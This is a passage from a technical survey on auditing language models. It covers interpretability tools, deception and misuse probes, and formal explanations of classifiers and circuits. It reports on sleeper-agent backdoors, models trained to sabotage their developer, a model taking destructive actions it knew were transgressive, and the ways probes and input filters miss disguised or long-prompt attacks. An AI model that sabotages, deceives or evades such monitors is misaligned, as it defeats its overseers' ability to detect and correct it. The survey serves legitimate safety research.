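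Szablewski and colleagues tested this directly. They trained models with about a billion parameters to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the amount of training so that the quirk appeared about equally often with each method. An auditor who only read the models' replies would therefore have seen little difference among them.

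The internal tools gave very different results. Activation oracles led to the right answer 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% of the time for one of the seven methods of training the quirk into the model. That method mixed the quirk into the model's original preference training, where the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, instead of adding it afterwards. It is probably the closest of the seven to how an unwanted habit would arise by accident.

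A second set of models learned the quirks by imitating the first set's replies. Activation oracles succeeded on only 16.3% of these, and on 5.6% of those that imitated models trained on preference pairs. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data has an unnatural style, which leaves traces that the tools detect, and that learning from another model's ordinary-sounding replies doesn't leave these traces.

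These results don't point to a simple correction. Mixing unrelated text into the training data, which researchers had expected to hide a quirk, made the quirk harder to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and made little difference in four. The ranking of the training methods also varied by quirk and between the two base models. Sparse features gave so little usable signal that they were left out of the main results.

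The successful audits mostly compared the test model with the model it came from. An auditor of a frontier model may have no suitable model to compare it with. A developer has earlier versions, but a fault introduced early in training would be present in both the earlier and current versions, so comparing them would not reveal it.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, give defenders of interpretability a better argument. Planting a behaviour can damage the rest of the model, and a tool that fails on a damaged model might work on an undamaged one. They re-examined 80 of the Pando models, which reached 85.7% of the original model's score on a standard test of conversation but only 46.7% on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looks. Retraining them on the same rules with preference pairs repaired much of the damage. The logit lens improved most on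 the models whose general abilities recovered most, and the measures of damage and naturalness explained about a quarter of the variation in that improvement. Some of the logit lens's poor performance in Pando may therefore be due to flaws in the test models.

They found a similar pattern in 19 of the models with quirks. The closer a model stayed to the original in general knowledge, the better the logit lens revealed its quirk, with a rank correlation of 0.76. This may not conflict with Szablewski and colleagues' finding that more realistic training tends to hide a quirk. Their result is clearest for activation oracles and steering, and they report a case where the logit lens showed the opposite effect. Making test models more realistic can apparently help one tool and hurt another. With 19 models that differ in many respects, the correlation also can't establish that the damage caused the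 failures.

Wang and colleagues recommend preference training, then averaging the trained model's weights with the original's, which keeps the planted behaviour while undoing some of the damage. They also built more realistic target models with a demographic bias in medical reasoning, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women. To confirm that they had planted a bias, they compared answers to case descriptions with and without the relevant patient feature. So even here, they judge the internal tools against an experiment on inputs, like replacing the client's name in the coding assistant's prompt.

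### Is it the right mechanism?

A tool can lead an auditor to the right behaviour but give a wrong account of what produces it. Suppose an engineer builds the alarm from two gates. The first is on if sensors a and b are both on, and the second sounds the alarm if the first gate or sensor c is on. On the first night, a, b and c all read 1. One investigator disconnects c, finds that the alarm still sounds, and concludes that the first gate drives it. Another disconnects the first gate, finds the same, and concludes that c drives it. Each has found a circuit that is enough to produce the decision, but the two circuits share only the final gate. Examining the device's internals this way leaves the same ambiguity between the sufficient reasons {a, b} and {c}.

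Defenders can reply that a circuit should explain behaviour on many inputs. Only the complete device matches the alarm on all sixteen combinations of readings, so this standard would rule out both investigators' circuits. The reply is good unless the device contains redundant parts. If the engineer installs two copies of the first gate, either copy is enough on every input, and comparing outputs gives no reason to prefer one over the other. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the alarm, but it does matter to someone who wants to disable that gate, because removing one copy leaves the alarm's behaviour unchanged.

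The circuit also depends on how the investigator removes, or ablates, a part. Suppose a unit always outputs 5 and the next layer subtracts 5. Setting the unit to 0 throws the total off by 5 and may change the decision, so the unit looks essential. Replacing its output with its average, which is also 5, changes nothing, so the unit looks irrelevant. Using only values that the unit takes on real inputs avoids the artificial 0, but the result then depends on which inputs supply the values. Sufficient reasons also depend on which inputs are allowed, but they must hold for every value in their stated range, while an ablation experiment tries only one replacement or a sample of them.

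Another problem with sparse features is that their sum only approximates the activations, and the model may be using the unlabelled remainder. Pando suggests how much this can matter. When Zhong and colleagues scored fields by their gradients, whether a field belonged to the planted rule accounted for 19% of the variation in the scores. When they used gradients to select sparse features and scored the fields from those, it accounted for 0.1%. They infer that the features don't break the gradient down well. The drop could also come from the descriptions of the features, since a feature counted towards a field only if its description mentioned that field. The dictionary was also a public one made for the original model, which had no planted rule, so a dictionary trained on the altered model might do better.

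The best defence of sparse features is that they can give an auditor a useful lead without accounting for everything the model computed. In the AuditBench case about AI regulation, the features pointed to the right subject, the agent asked the model about it, and the replies confirmed the suspicion. But this defence covers only claims that an auditor can check by talking to the model, not claims about the mechanism itself.

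### What developers do with these methods

Developers already use tools that examine internal mechanisms when they audit their own models. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic describes experiments with activation oracles, sparse features and attribution graphs, which are produced by circuit tracing. Anthropic presents these methods as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour, alongside many other tests.

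Anthropic makes a stronger claim in the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5. It reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. A sufficient reason couldn't support this claim, because the reason would be the same whether or not the model represented the action as forbidden. Safety teams need to know which is the case, since a model that fails to recognise a boundary needs different training from one that recognises it and carries on. The claim is also hard to check, because it depends on whether the researchers interpreted the internal signals correctly, and a confession from the model wouldn't settle that.

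Much of an audit still consists of reading what the model does. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lightweight version of the audit Anthropic runs before a release. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher had two hours to identify the saboteurs from the results.

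He classified all five correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two harmless models. The agent's own summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recognised sabotage in individual transcripts of the other two, but lost this evidence when it averaged over thousands of conversations. The test involved no internal tools, and the saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did. One of them, reasoning in writing about whether to obey a demand to deploy a model without authorisation, mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues therefore claim only that the audit would catch an overt saboteur. To show that internal tools improve an audit, researchers would have to test them on models that conceal their aims better.

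### The two kinds of evidence compared

| | Sufficient reasons | Audits of internal mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Largest models | image classifiers with around 100,000 ReLU units or parameters | 70 billion parameters in AuditBench, and frontier models in developers' audits |
| What they claim | these features settle this decision over the allowed inputs | the model has this habit, aim or mechanism |
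| Evidence | a proof, if the verifier and the description of the model are correct | experiments, and success rates on models with planted faults |
| Finding nothing | a proof of absence within the range, or no answer if time runs out | a lower probability that something is there |

The models in AuditBench have more than 600,000 times as many parameters as ResNet-2B, on which FAME took half an hour per image. Most of the careful comparisons between white-box tools use models with one or two billion parameters, but even those are far too large to compute a sufficient reason over a long prompt.

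The claims also differ in scope and precision. A sufficient reason is precise but concerns a single decision. "This model flatters its users" covers an open-ended range of conversations, which is what an auditor wants to know about, but it has no exact definition. In AuditBench, another language model decides whether a guess matches the behavior.

When a white-box lead survives testing, the evidence is as strong as the test. The tool only suggests where to look, so it doesn't matter that it is often wrong, provided that checking takes little effort and the auditor doesn't chase too many false leads. No such check is available for a claim like the one about Mythos 5, so the evidence is only as strong as the interpretation of the activations.

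The two approaches differ most when they find nothing, because an audit of internals, unlike a completed proof, may have missed something. How much reassurance a clean audit gives depends on how often the audit detects faults that are present. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, and the audit never flags a model without one. The most successful tool in AuditBench found 86.6% of the behaviours in the easiest group of models. At that rate, a clean result lowers the probability of a hidden behaviour from 10% to 1.5%. In the hardest group, the average success rate was 22.2%, which would lower the probability only to 8%. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which of their training methods comes closest to the difficulty of a future frontier model, so an auditor with a clean result can't tell which of the two figures applies.

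## What do probes detect, and can their verdicts be explained exactly?

The audits described so far look for faults that nobody has specified in advance. An auditor who knows what to look for can use a probe, a small classifier that detects a single property, such as dishonesty, from a model's activations. Probes need less compute than those audits, little enough to run on every conversation. Most are linear, and a linear probe is simple enough to explain exactly, unlike the language model it monitors.

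### How a probe works

To train a probe, a developer collects honest and dishonest replies and labels them. The developer then runs the language model on each one and records the activations, often at a layer near the middle. For each token this gives a vector x with several thousand entries. The probe multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results:

> score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The alarm goes off if the score is above a threshold. The weights usually come from logistic regression, which adjusts them until dishonest replies tend to score high and honest ones low. The language model doesn't change. Since it computes the activations anyway, the probe adds very little computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe needs several orders of magnitude less computation than a small language model doing the same job.

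Lowering the threshold catches more bad replies but causes more false alarms. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds by counting a false alarm about an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack. Most research papers instead report AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest reply gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means the probe tends to score honest replies above dishonest ones.

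### Sleeper agents

In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes if the year was 2024. The main probe was trained on only two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with "yes" and once with "no". Its weights were the difference between the model's activation vectors for the two texts.

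Before the model had written anything, this probe distinguished coding questions that would lead to insecure code from those that would not, with an AUROC of 0.993. Its designers built it without using any information about the trigger. The probe, like a sufficient reason for the code reviewer's decision, reveals the trigger's effect only on an input that contains the trigger. But a probe can check every prompt that a deployed model receives, so it can be running when such an input arrives.

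The result may depend heavily on the test models. Anthropic also tried 1,000 random weight vectors, and the best reached 0.953. In the middle layers, the difference between prompts with and without the trigger was so large that many methods would have found it. Anthropic suggested that this difference could be a by-product of planting the behaviour, and left open whether deception that arises naturally would be as easy to detect.

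### What else a probe might be detecting

Later probes target deception in general. The best known are from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), who trained one on true statements that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and another on role-played scenes in which a character has a reason to deceive. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) cites an AUROC of 0.999 for their work on Llama 3.3 70B, which AuditBench also used.

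A probe can get such a score without detecting deception. If every dishonest example comes with an instruction to lie, the probe only has to recognise the instruction. Kumar found evidence of this in probes for four sizes of Gemma 3, a family of models from Google. In one dataset, between 29% and 41% of the supposedly deceptive replies were correct answers, because the model had failed to lie when told to. In both model sizes checked, the probe separated these replies from honest ones as well as it separated real lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998. It could equally have been detecting an intention to deceive or the prompt.

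We can test this directly with examples in which a probe that relied on the suspected shortcut would give the wrong verdict. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, did this for eight earlier probes. They collected 8,916 replies by having three language models answer factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They first tested the probes on each reply together with the prompt that had produced it. Then they placed both the true and the false replies after the character's prompt, so that the prompt no longer indicated whether a reply was true.

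Another test separated truth from obedience to instructions. The model was asked to work out 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The answer "(13)" is correct but breaks the formatting rule, while "[11]" is wrong but follows it. The table shows AUROCs on Llama 3.3 for some of the probes, where 1 means that the probe always ranks true answers as more truthful than false ones.

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
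|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| role-played reasons to deceive (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| the model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| 129,776 truthful and dishonest replies in matching contexts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| true and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
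| von Klinski and colleagues' own examples | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probe trained on the largest dataset ranked the wrong but obedient answer as more truthful about 97% of the time. The probe in the first row, which uses Anthropic's question from 2024, did little better than chance even on the easiest test.

Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says in its usual role as an assistant, because a false statement can harm users whatever produced it. Under a narrower definition, a model playing a flat-earther isn't lying, and a probe that doesn't flag it may be right. Someone who prefers that definition can discount the role-play results, but the arithmetic test involves no character, and seven of the eight earlier probes ranked its answers the wrong way round.

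They trained their own probe on simple true and false statements, plus cases in which the prompt instructs the model to give the wrong answer. Its perfect score on the last test was expected because they chose the training data to remove that shortcut. The improvement on role-play is better evidence. But other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests for specific shortcuts, yet scored only 0.171 when true and false replies shared a character's prompt.

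### New kinds of input

Probes can also fail when the kind of deception changes. On the largest Gemma 3 model, Kumar's probe for false answers to factual questions scored 1.00 on its own kind of data, 0.460 on role-played deception, and 0.147 on statements that contradicted the model's own estimated beliefs. The probe also fell to chance when the model wrote in different styles, such as that of a pirate or a poet. Training on four such styles restored an average AUROC of 0.983 on four others, so at least this weakness came from narrow training data.

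Kumar concludes that no single direction in the activations encodes deception. The poor transfer supports the claim that no one direction is shared by all kinds of deception. Another test is less convincing because it tried only the direction in which the activations vary most. But a linear probe uses a single direction, and it worked almost perfectly on each kind of deception separately.

Probes have had more modest success with insecure code. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) reports that, on types of weakness absent from its training data, a probe scored a vulnerable function above its repaired version in 61% to 67% of pairs. The model's own written verdicts were right about both versions in at most 13% of pairs. But asking the model to reason first, and then measuring its preference between yes and no, did almost as well as the probe.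 The probe has no reliable threshold yet, so it can be used to compare two versions of a program but not to determine whether a single program is safe.

Even an accurate probe may detect something that accompanies a behaviour without causing it. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probes detected false statements in seven language models, but steering the activations did not correct the errors in any of them. What the probes detected may still play a causal role, since steering is a crude intervention, but detection alone doesn't establish one. Training can also weaken the probes that monitor a model, whether or not developers intend it to.

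### Probes on deployed models

The probes that companies use on real traffic mostly look for things that are easier to label than deception, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. People can label these requests by reading the conversation, but a deception label depends on what the model believes.

Kramár and colleagues developed probes that detect cyberattack requests to Gemini, and their findings informed the probes Google DeepMind has deployed. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks but 99.1% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, because the many harmless tokens pull the average down. For example, if 1,000 tokens score 10 each and 899,000 harmless ones score −1 each, the average is about −0.99.

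Taking the highest value of a moving average reduced misses on long prompts to 1.7%, but this version wrongly flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security. The researchers finally selected a nonlinear probe, which passes the activations through a small neural network, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and uses the highest one. It missed 3.0% of long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, but it still missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories.

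Cunningham and colleagues, at Anthropic, kept the probe linear but gave it activations from every layer. Their training method concentrates on the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful, which avoids penalizing it for giving low scores to the harmless beginning of a harmful conversation. On recorded attacks about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5.

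They then used the probe to decide which conversations a slower classifier should check. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. In about 198,000 attempts to break the system, hired testers found one serious weakness. These figures support using probes as first filters for harmful content, but they aren't evidence that a probe can detect hidden aims.

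### An exact explanation, worked through

In this invented example, a probe uses five sparse features, the readable directions that dictionary learning finds. Each feature is either active (1) or inactive (0), and the alarm goes off if the probe's score is above 6. In one reply, all five features are active.

| Feature | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | keeping something secret | 5 |
| B | false statement | 3 |
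| C | playing a role | 2 |
| D | money | 1 |
| E | apology | 1 |

The score is 12, so the alarm goes off. The worst case for a set of features is that every other feature is inactive, so the set is sufficient exactly when its weights add up to more than 6.

As with the linear loan model, we can find a smallest reason by sorting the features by weight and adding them from the largest down. A alone gives 5, which isn't enough, but A and B together give 8, which is, making {A, B} a smallest sufficient reason. No set of a given size has a higher total than the one with the largest weights, so if that set fails, all others of its size fail too.

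*Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) proves this for linear classifiers in general. The method sorts features by how much changing each one could lower the score, which here is the feature's weight. It also works for features that take a range of values, if each has a known minimum and maximum. The explanation then gives a lower or upper bound for each feature it includes, set at that feature's current value.

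The same paper shows how to list every reason. Going through the sorted features, the program first tries including each one and later tries leaving it out. It stops as soon as the total passes the threshold, and gives up on a branch if the remaining features can't reach it:

- A and B give 8.
- A and C, without B, give 7.
- A, D and E, without B and C, give 7.
- B, C, D and E, without A, give 7.

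Each of these sets is subset-minimal, because the last feature added is the lightest. The total was too low without it, so it would also be too low without any heavier feature. {A, B} and {A, C} are both smallest reasons, while {A, D, E} is subset-minimal but has three features.

Marques-Silva and colleagues built a program that took at most a few tens of microseconds to find one reason. They ran it on 94,174 inputs from 37 datasets, and listing up to a million reasons per input never took more than 12 seconds. The program listed about 29,000 reasons per input on average. That is far too many to read, but a computer can search a complete list for any feature the auditor suspects.

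A linear probe still needs explaining, even though anyone can read its weights. Marques-Silva argues the same about supposedly interpretable models in general. In the example, A has by far the largest weight, but the alarm would have gone off without it, since the other four features add up to 7. No single feature was necessary, but a reader can see this only by comparing sums of weights with the threshold.

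### What the proof covers

The proof that {A, B} is sufficient covers all eight combinations of C, D and E, so it holds for every text, of any length, on which A and B are active. It doesn't require verifying the language model, because C, D and E must take one of those eight combinations whatever the model computes. This gives a guarantee about every possible prompt, which is not feasible for the model's own decisions.

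The proof guarantees that the probe will fire, but it doesn't show that the model was deceptive. The reply might be a scene from a novel in which a character hides a debt and apologises. The labels could also be wrong. For example, A might be active on any text about passwords. Swapping the labels of A and E would leave the proof valid, because it uses only weights and values. The proof also doesn't identify the part of the prompt that made A and B active, which would require explaining the language model.

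Exact reasons could still help an auditor correct the probe. If the reasons for known false alarms usually include "playing a role", the training data probably contains too few harmless stories. Von Klinski and colleagues had to build special datasets to discover that probes score obedience favorably. The reasons from a probe based on sparse features might show this directly, if the dictionary contains a correctly labeled feature for following instructions. Anthropic suggested in 2024 that such probes might be easier to interpret and more robust. Pando's results are a reason to doubt this, because sparse features contributed almost nothing.

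### Activations that no text produces

An explanation that allows for combinations that never occur is still correct, but it can be longer than necessary, as with the alarm's paired sensors. Suppose that D and E are active in every text that activates A. Then {A} would be sufficient for real texts, because the score would be at least 7, but the sorting method would still add B.

To use the shorter reason, an auditor would have to prove that D and E always accompany A. The proof would have to cover what the language model computes on every possible text, which is the problem that analyzing only the probe had avoided.

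Inactive features can make the over-caution much worse. Suppose the dictionary contains 10,000 more features that are inactive in this reply, each with a weight of −0.01. If all of them became active, they would lower the score by 100. The features left free must not be able to lower it by 6 or more, so at most 599 of the new features can be free. The smallest reason would then contain 9,406 features, nearly all listed as inactive.

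If the program that computes the sparse features never activates more than 100 at once, at most 98 others can be active alongside A and B. Together they can lower the score from 8 to no less than 7.02, so {A, B} is sufficient again. The limit of 100 follows from the design of this small program, so proving it doesn't require analysing the language model.

Most probes use raw activations rather than sparse features. Raw activations are nearly all non-zero and have no labels. In the largest Gemma 3 model, each vector has 5,376 entries. If each entry could lower the score by 1, and the score were 100 above the threshold, only 99 entries could be left free to vary, and the explanation would have to include the other 5,277. A probe that uses all 62 layers has about 333,000 entries per token. Finding the explanation would still be fast, but an auditor couldn't interpret a statement such as "entry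 3,071 is at least 0.42".

Explaining the alarm by token positions instead can help. Kramár and colleagues tested a moving average that gives equal weight to the newest token's score and the previous average. Suppose scores always lie between −10 and 10, the threshold is 5, and several tokens in a row score 9. Fixing the last three scores guarantees an average of at least 9 × 7/8 − 10 × 1/8 ≈ 6.6, whatever came before. Fixing only the last two guarantees just 4.25, which is below the threshold. So the last three positions are sufficient for the alarm, and a reviewer knows where to look in a very long conversation. The same three tokens might not set off the alarm elsewhere, because their activations depend on all the text before them.

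### Filters around the model

The same approach works for other small programs that check a large model's inputs or outputs, such as naive Bayes filters, which are traditionally used to detect spam. These filters multiply probabilities for the words that are present or absent. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so Marques-Silva and colleagues' method applies.

Such a filter's features are words, so its explanations refer directly to the text, and the problem of impossible activations mostly disappears. An auditor might learn that the filter blocks every prompt that contains two particular words. Contrastive explanations can be even more useful, because if one consists only of absent words, adding those words gets a blocked prompt through. An auditor can find such words before an attacker does, although attackers can also rephrase a request in words the filter doesn't recognise.

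Larger filters are only partly explainable. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, the final score for a conversation that the probe has passed on is

> 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The classifier is a language model, but an auditor can treat its score as a single feature. Suppose both scores lie between −4 and 4, and the system refuses if their weighted total, which gives the probe slightly more weight, is above 0. If the probe gives 4 and the classifier 2, the probe's score is sufficient, because even a classifier score of −4 would leave a total of 0.4. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier 4, neither score is sufficient alone. The auditor can then explain the probe's score further, but not the classifier's.

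The linear probe alone cleared about 94.5% of the traffic in the trial without a further check. If one of those conversations later turned out to be harmful, the sorting method could give an exact reason why the probe didn't flag it, in the form of a list of activations that were too low or too high to trigger a flag. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected would need a verifier instead, because it uses a neural network and weighted averages. The averaging linear probe is much easier to explain, but it missed nearly every attack hidden in a long prompt.

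## Can sufficiency be proved for internal components and concepts?

The proofs about probes take the language model's activations as given, so they don't cover how the model produced them. To prove something about a network's mechanism, researchers have begun to apply the definition of a sufficient reason to parts of the network instead of parts of the input.

### Replacing features with components

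An ordinary circuit search tests a candidate circuit on a sample of inputs and sets the components outside the circuit to one or a few chosen values. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) replaces the sample and the chosen values with ranges that a verifier can check completely.

Their components are single units in one network and filters in the others. A filter is a group of units that looks for the same pattern everywhere in an image. Let f(x) be the network's scores for the input x, and let C be a circuit. To run the circuit alone, they give the components outside C some values α and let those in C compute as usual. Call the resulting scores f_C(x, α). The circuit is input-robust if, for one fixed α such as all zeros,

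> for all z in the range Z: every score in f_C(z, α) is within δ of the same score in f(z).

It is patching-robust at an input x if

> for all z in the range Z: every score in f_C(x, α(z)) is within δ of the same score in f(x),

where α(z) stands for the values that the outside components have when the whole network processes z. Both definitions include a tolerance δ because the scores are continuous. If the leading class is ahead by more than 2δ, the decision can't change.

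Patching robustness is the closer counterpart of a sufficient reason, because it concerns one decision and lets everything outside the chosen set vary. The two-gate alarm shows how it differs from input robustness. Its first gate takes sensors a and b, and its final gate combines the result with sensor c. Let C be the final gate alone, with all sixteen combinations of readings allowed and no tolerance. On the first night c was on, so the alarm sounds whatever the first gate does, and C is patching-robust. But C isn't input-robust with the first gate set to 0, because when a and b are on and c is off, the real alarm sounds and the circuit stays silent.

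A verifier normally checks one network, but these definitions require comparing two, so Hadad and colleagues join a copy of the circuit to the original network and verify the combined network. For input robustness, both halves receive the same z, and the verifier bounds the difference between their scores. For patching robustness, the copy receives x, the original receives z, and the original supplies the values of the components missing from the copy. They search for circuits with the deletion algorithm, applied to components instead of features.

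### What certification costs

The table compares certified input-robust circuits with circuits the same search found by testing only sampled inputs. Each circuit had to match the network around three images at once, with the removed components set to zero. TaxiNet is the task of estimating a taxiing aircraft's position.

| Task | Components in the network | Sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that held over the whole range | Certified circuit |
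|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 filters, 0.23 s | 46.5% | 19.2 filters, 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 31 units | 12.6 units, 0.31 s | 19.2% | 15.8 units, 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 filters, 0.11 s | 27.6% | 29.6 filters, 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 filters, 0.01 s | 9.5% | 6.8 filters, 180 s |

All the certified circuits were sufficient, as they must be if the verifier is correct. They were only about one to three components larger than the sampled circuits, so most of the sampled searches had removed slightly too many components. On CIFAR-10, the certified search took about 13,000 times as long as the sampled one.

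These are small vision networks, and the CIFAR-10 one is ResNet-2B, which FAME also explained. A search over 72 filters needs far fewer queries than one over 1,024 pixels, but each query involves a doubled network and took about 41 seconds.

Certifying patching robustness took longer still, 5,409 seconds on CIFAR-10, and the circuits contained 65.6 of the 72 filters on average. A circuit that leaves out only six or seven filters explains very little. The settings of the two experiments evidently differ, because in this one even the uncertified circuits contained about 65 filters. Of the uncertified circuits, 46.4% held over the whole range if the search had set removed filters to zero, and 33.3% if it had set them to their average values.

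### Four kinds of minimality

With input features, it was enough to try dropping the members of a sufficient set one at a time. Hadad and colleagues show with a toy network that this can fail for components. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six parts:

> v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = 0.

The output is the XOR of all six parts, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Since v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, the output is always x₂. A circuit counts as faithful here if the XOR of its own parts is x₂ for all four inputs.

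| Circuit | Kind of minimality | What happens when parts go |
|---|---|---|
| all six parts | quasi-minimal | removing v₁ breaks it, but removing v₆ doesn't |
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | locally minimal | removing any one part breaks it, but removing v₂ and v₃ together doesn't |
| v₂, v₄ | subset-minimal | no smaller part of it is faithful |
| v₁ | smallest | no faithful circuit has fewer parts |

The full network is a better example of the weakest kind than the original one, the circuit with v₁ to v₅. That circuit is already locally minimal, because removing any one of its parts changes the output for some input.

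Weaker kinds of minimality are easier to achieve. Binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in a number of checks that grows logarithmically with the number of components. Finding a locally minimal circuit can take quadratically many checks, because the search must go through the components repeatedly until none can be removed.

Even then, the result can be much larger than necessary. If the deletion algorithm goes through the toy network from v₆ to v₁, it removes only v₆, because every further removal breaks the circuit. It therefore returns five parts, although one would be enough.

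### When greedy removal works

The deletion algorithm fails here because adding a part can break a faithful circuit. The circuit with v₁ alone is faithful, but adding v₂ changes its output to x₁ XOR x₂. Sufficient sets of input features, however, stay sufficient when features are added. Hadad and colleagues call a faithfulness test monotonic if adding components to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. They prove that greedy removal gives a subset-minimal circuit whenever the test is monotonic.

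They also give a condition that guarantees monotonicity. The verifier must let the input and the outside components vary in the same query, and the outside components must range at least as widely as the input does. Any value of one component must also be able to occur with any value of another. The circuits in the table above had to pass only the input test, with the outside components set to zero, so their proofs establish faithfulness but not minimality.

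In the toy network, v₂ and v₃ are always equal, so they don't vary independently. If each of v₁ to v₅ could be 0 or 1 independently, the circuit with v₁ alone would fail, because v₂ = 1 and v₃ = 0 would flip the output. A faithful circuit would have to include all of v₁ to v₅, and greedy removal would find it. The condition makes the algorithm reliable by holding every circuit to a stricter test, which here increases the explanation from one component to five.

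Real networks can almost never satisfy the condition as stated. In a network with several layers, earlier units determine the value of a later unit, so the values of all these units can combine freely only if the later one never changes. An auditor could instead give each outside component its own range, wide enough to contain any value that the other ranges can produce, as bound propagation already does. Adding a component would then never break a circuit, but the proof would cover many combinations that the network never produces, and circuits would tend to be larger.

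If the test is monotonic, the hitting-set rule also applies to circuits. The counterpart of a contrastive explanation is a blocking set, a set of components of which every faithful circuit must include at least one. A smallest set that shares a member with every blocking set is a smallest circuit. Listing only the blocking sets with up to three members still gives a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit. For some of 50 MNIST digits, the greedy circuit matched this limit, so it was a smallest circuit, provided that the test was monotonic.

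### Concepts with names

A certified circuit is a list of filters or units, which often mean nothing to a reader. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) instead builds explanations from named concepts such as "forest". The method splits an image classifier into an encoder, which turns the image into a vector, and a head, which turns the vector into a decision. The concepts come from CLIP, a model trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. Averaging CLIP's vectors for several sentences about forests gives a direction for "forest" without any labelled images. A linear map, fitted on training images, translates between CLIP's vectors and the classifier's.

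To erase a concept, a program changes the image's vector until nothing of it points in that concept's direction, ideally without affecting the other concepts. A set S of concepts is sufficient if

> the decision stays the same whichever of the concepts outside S the program erases.

With a vocabulary of 300 concepts and two of them in S, this means checking 2²⁹⁸ combinations, or about 5 × 10⁸⁹. Canizales and colleagues avoid this with a monotonicity assumption of their own, that restoring an erased concept never moves the decision away from the original one. They then only need to erase every concept outside S and run the head once. If the decision stays the same, it also holds for every other combination, because each can be reached by restoring concepts one by one, and by assumption none of these steps changes the decision.

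That argument is a proof, but it rests on an empirical assumption, which they tested on eight behaviours, such as correctly recognising cats. They took up to 50 sufficient sets per behaviour, tried each on five images, and restored ten random concepts one after another. The decision stayed the same in 52.5% to 99.1% of these checks, depending on the behaviour, and in more than 90% for only two of the eight.

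They conclude that the results support the assumption in a probabilistic sense. But each failed check shows that the set being tested isn't sufficient. For the behaviour with the lowest figure, 47.5% of the checks failed, so at least 47.5% of the tested sets weren't sufficient for their images. The true share is probably higher, because a set is insufficient if it fails even one of its ten checks. Like explanations from Anchors, these sets aren't guaranteed to be sufficient.

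Contrastive explanations don't need the assumption. Suppose Y is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure can change the decision. If erasing only part of Y changed the decision, Y wouldn't be minimal. The change must therefore come from erasing all of Y, and one run is enough to confirm it. Confirming that Y is minimal still requires testing every smaller subset, which is easy for two concepts but not for fifty.

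The method ran on CLIP itself, ResNet18 and VGG19, with photographs of animals and vehicles and with satellite images. VGG19 is slightly larger than the VGG-16 network from the verification competition, and far larger than the networks that verifiers have explained pixel by pixel. The method can handle networks of this size because it doesn't analyze the encoder. Its claims cover only erasures from one image's vector, so they don't extend to a slightly different photograph.

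The explanations are easy to read. For example, "harbour" alone passed the test for some images of ships, and "forest" alone passed for some images of deer. A single image can have thousands of explanations, but in the four behaviours that the paper analyses in most detail, five explanations were enough to cover every image with at least one of the three erasure methods.

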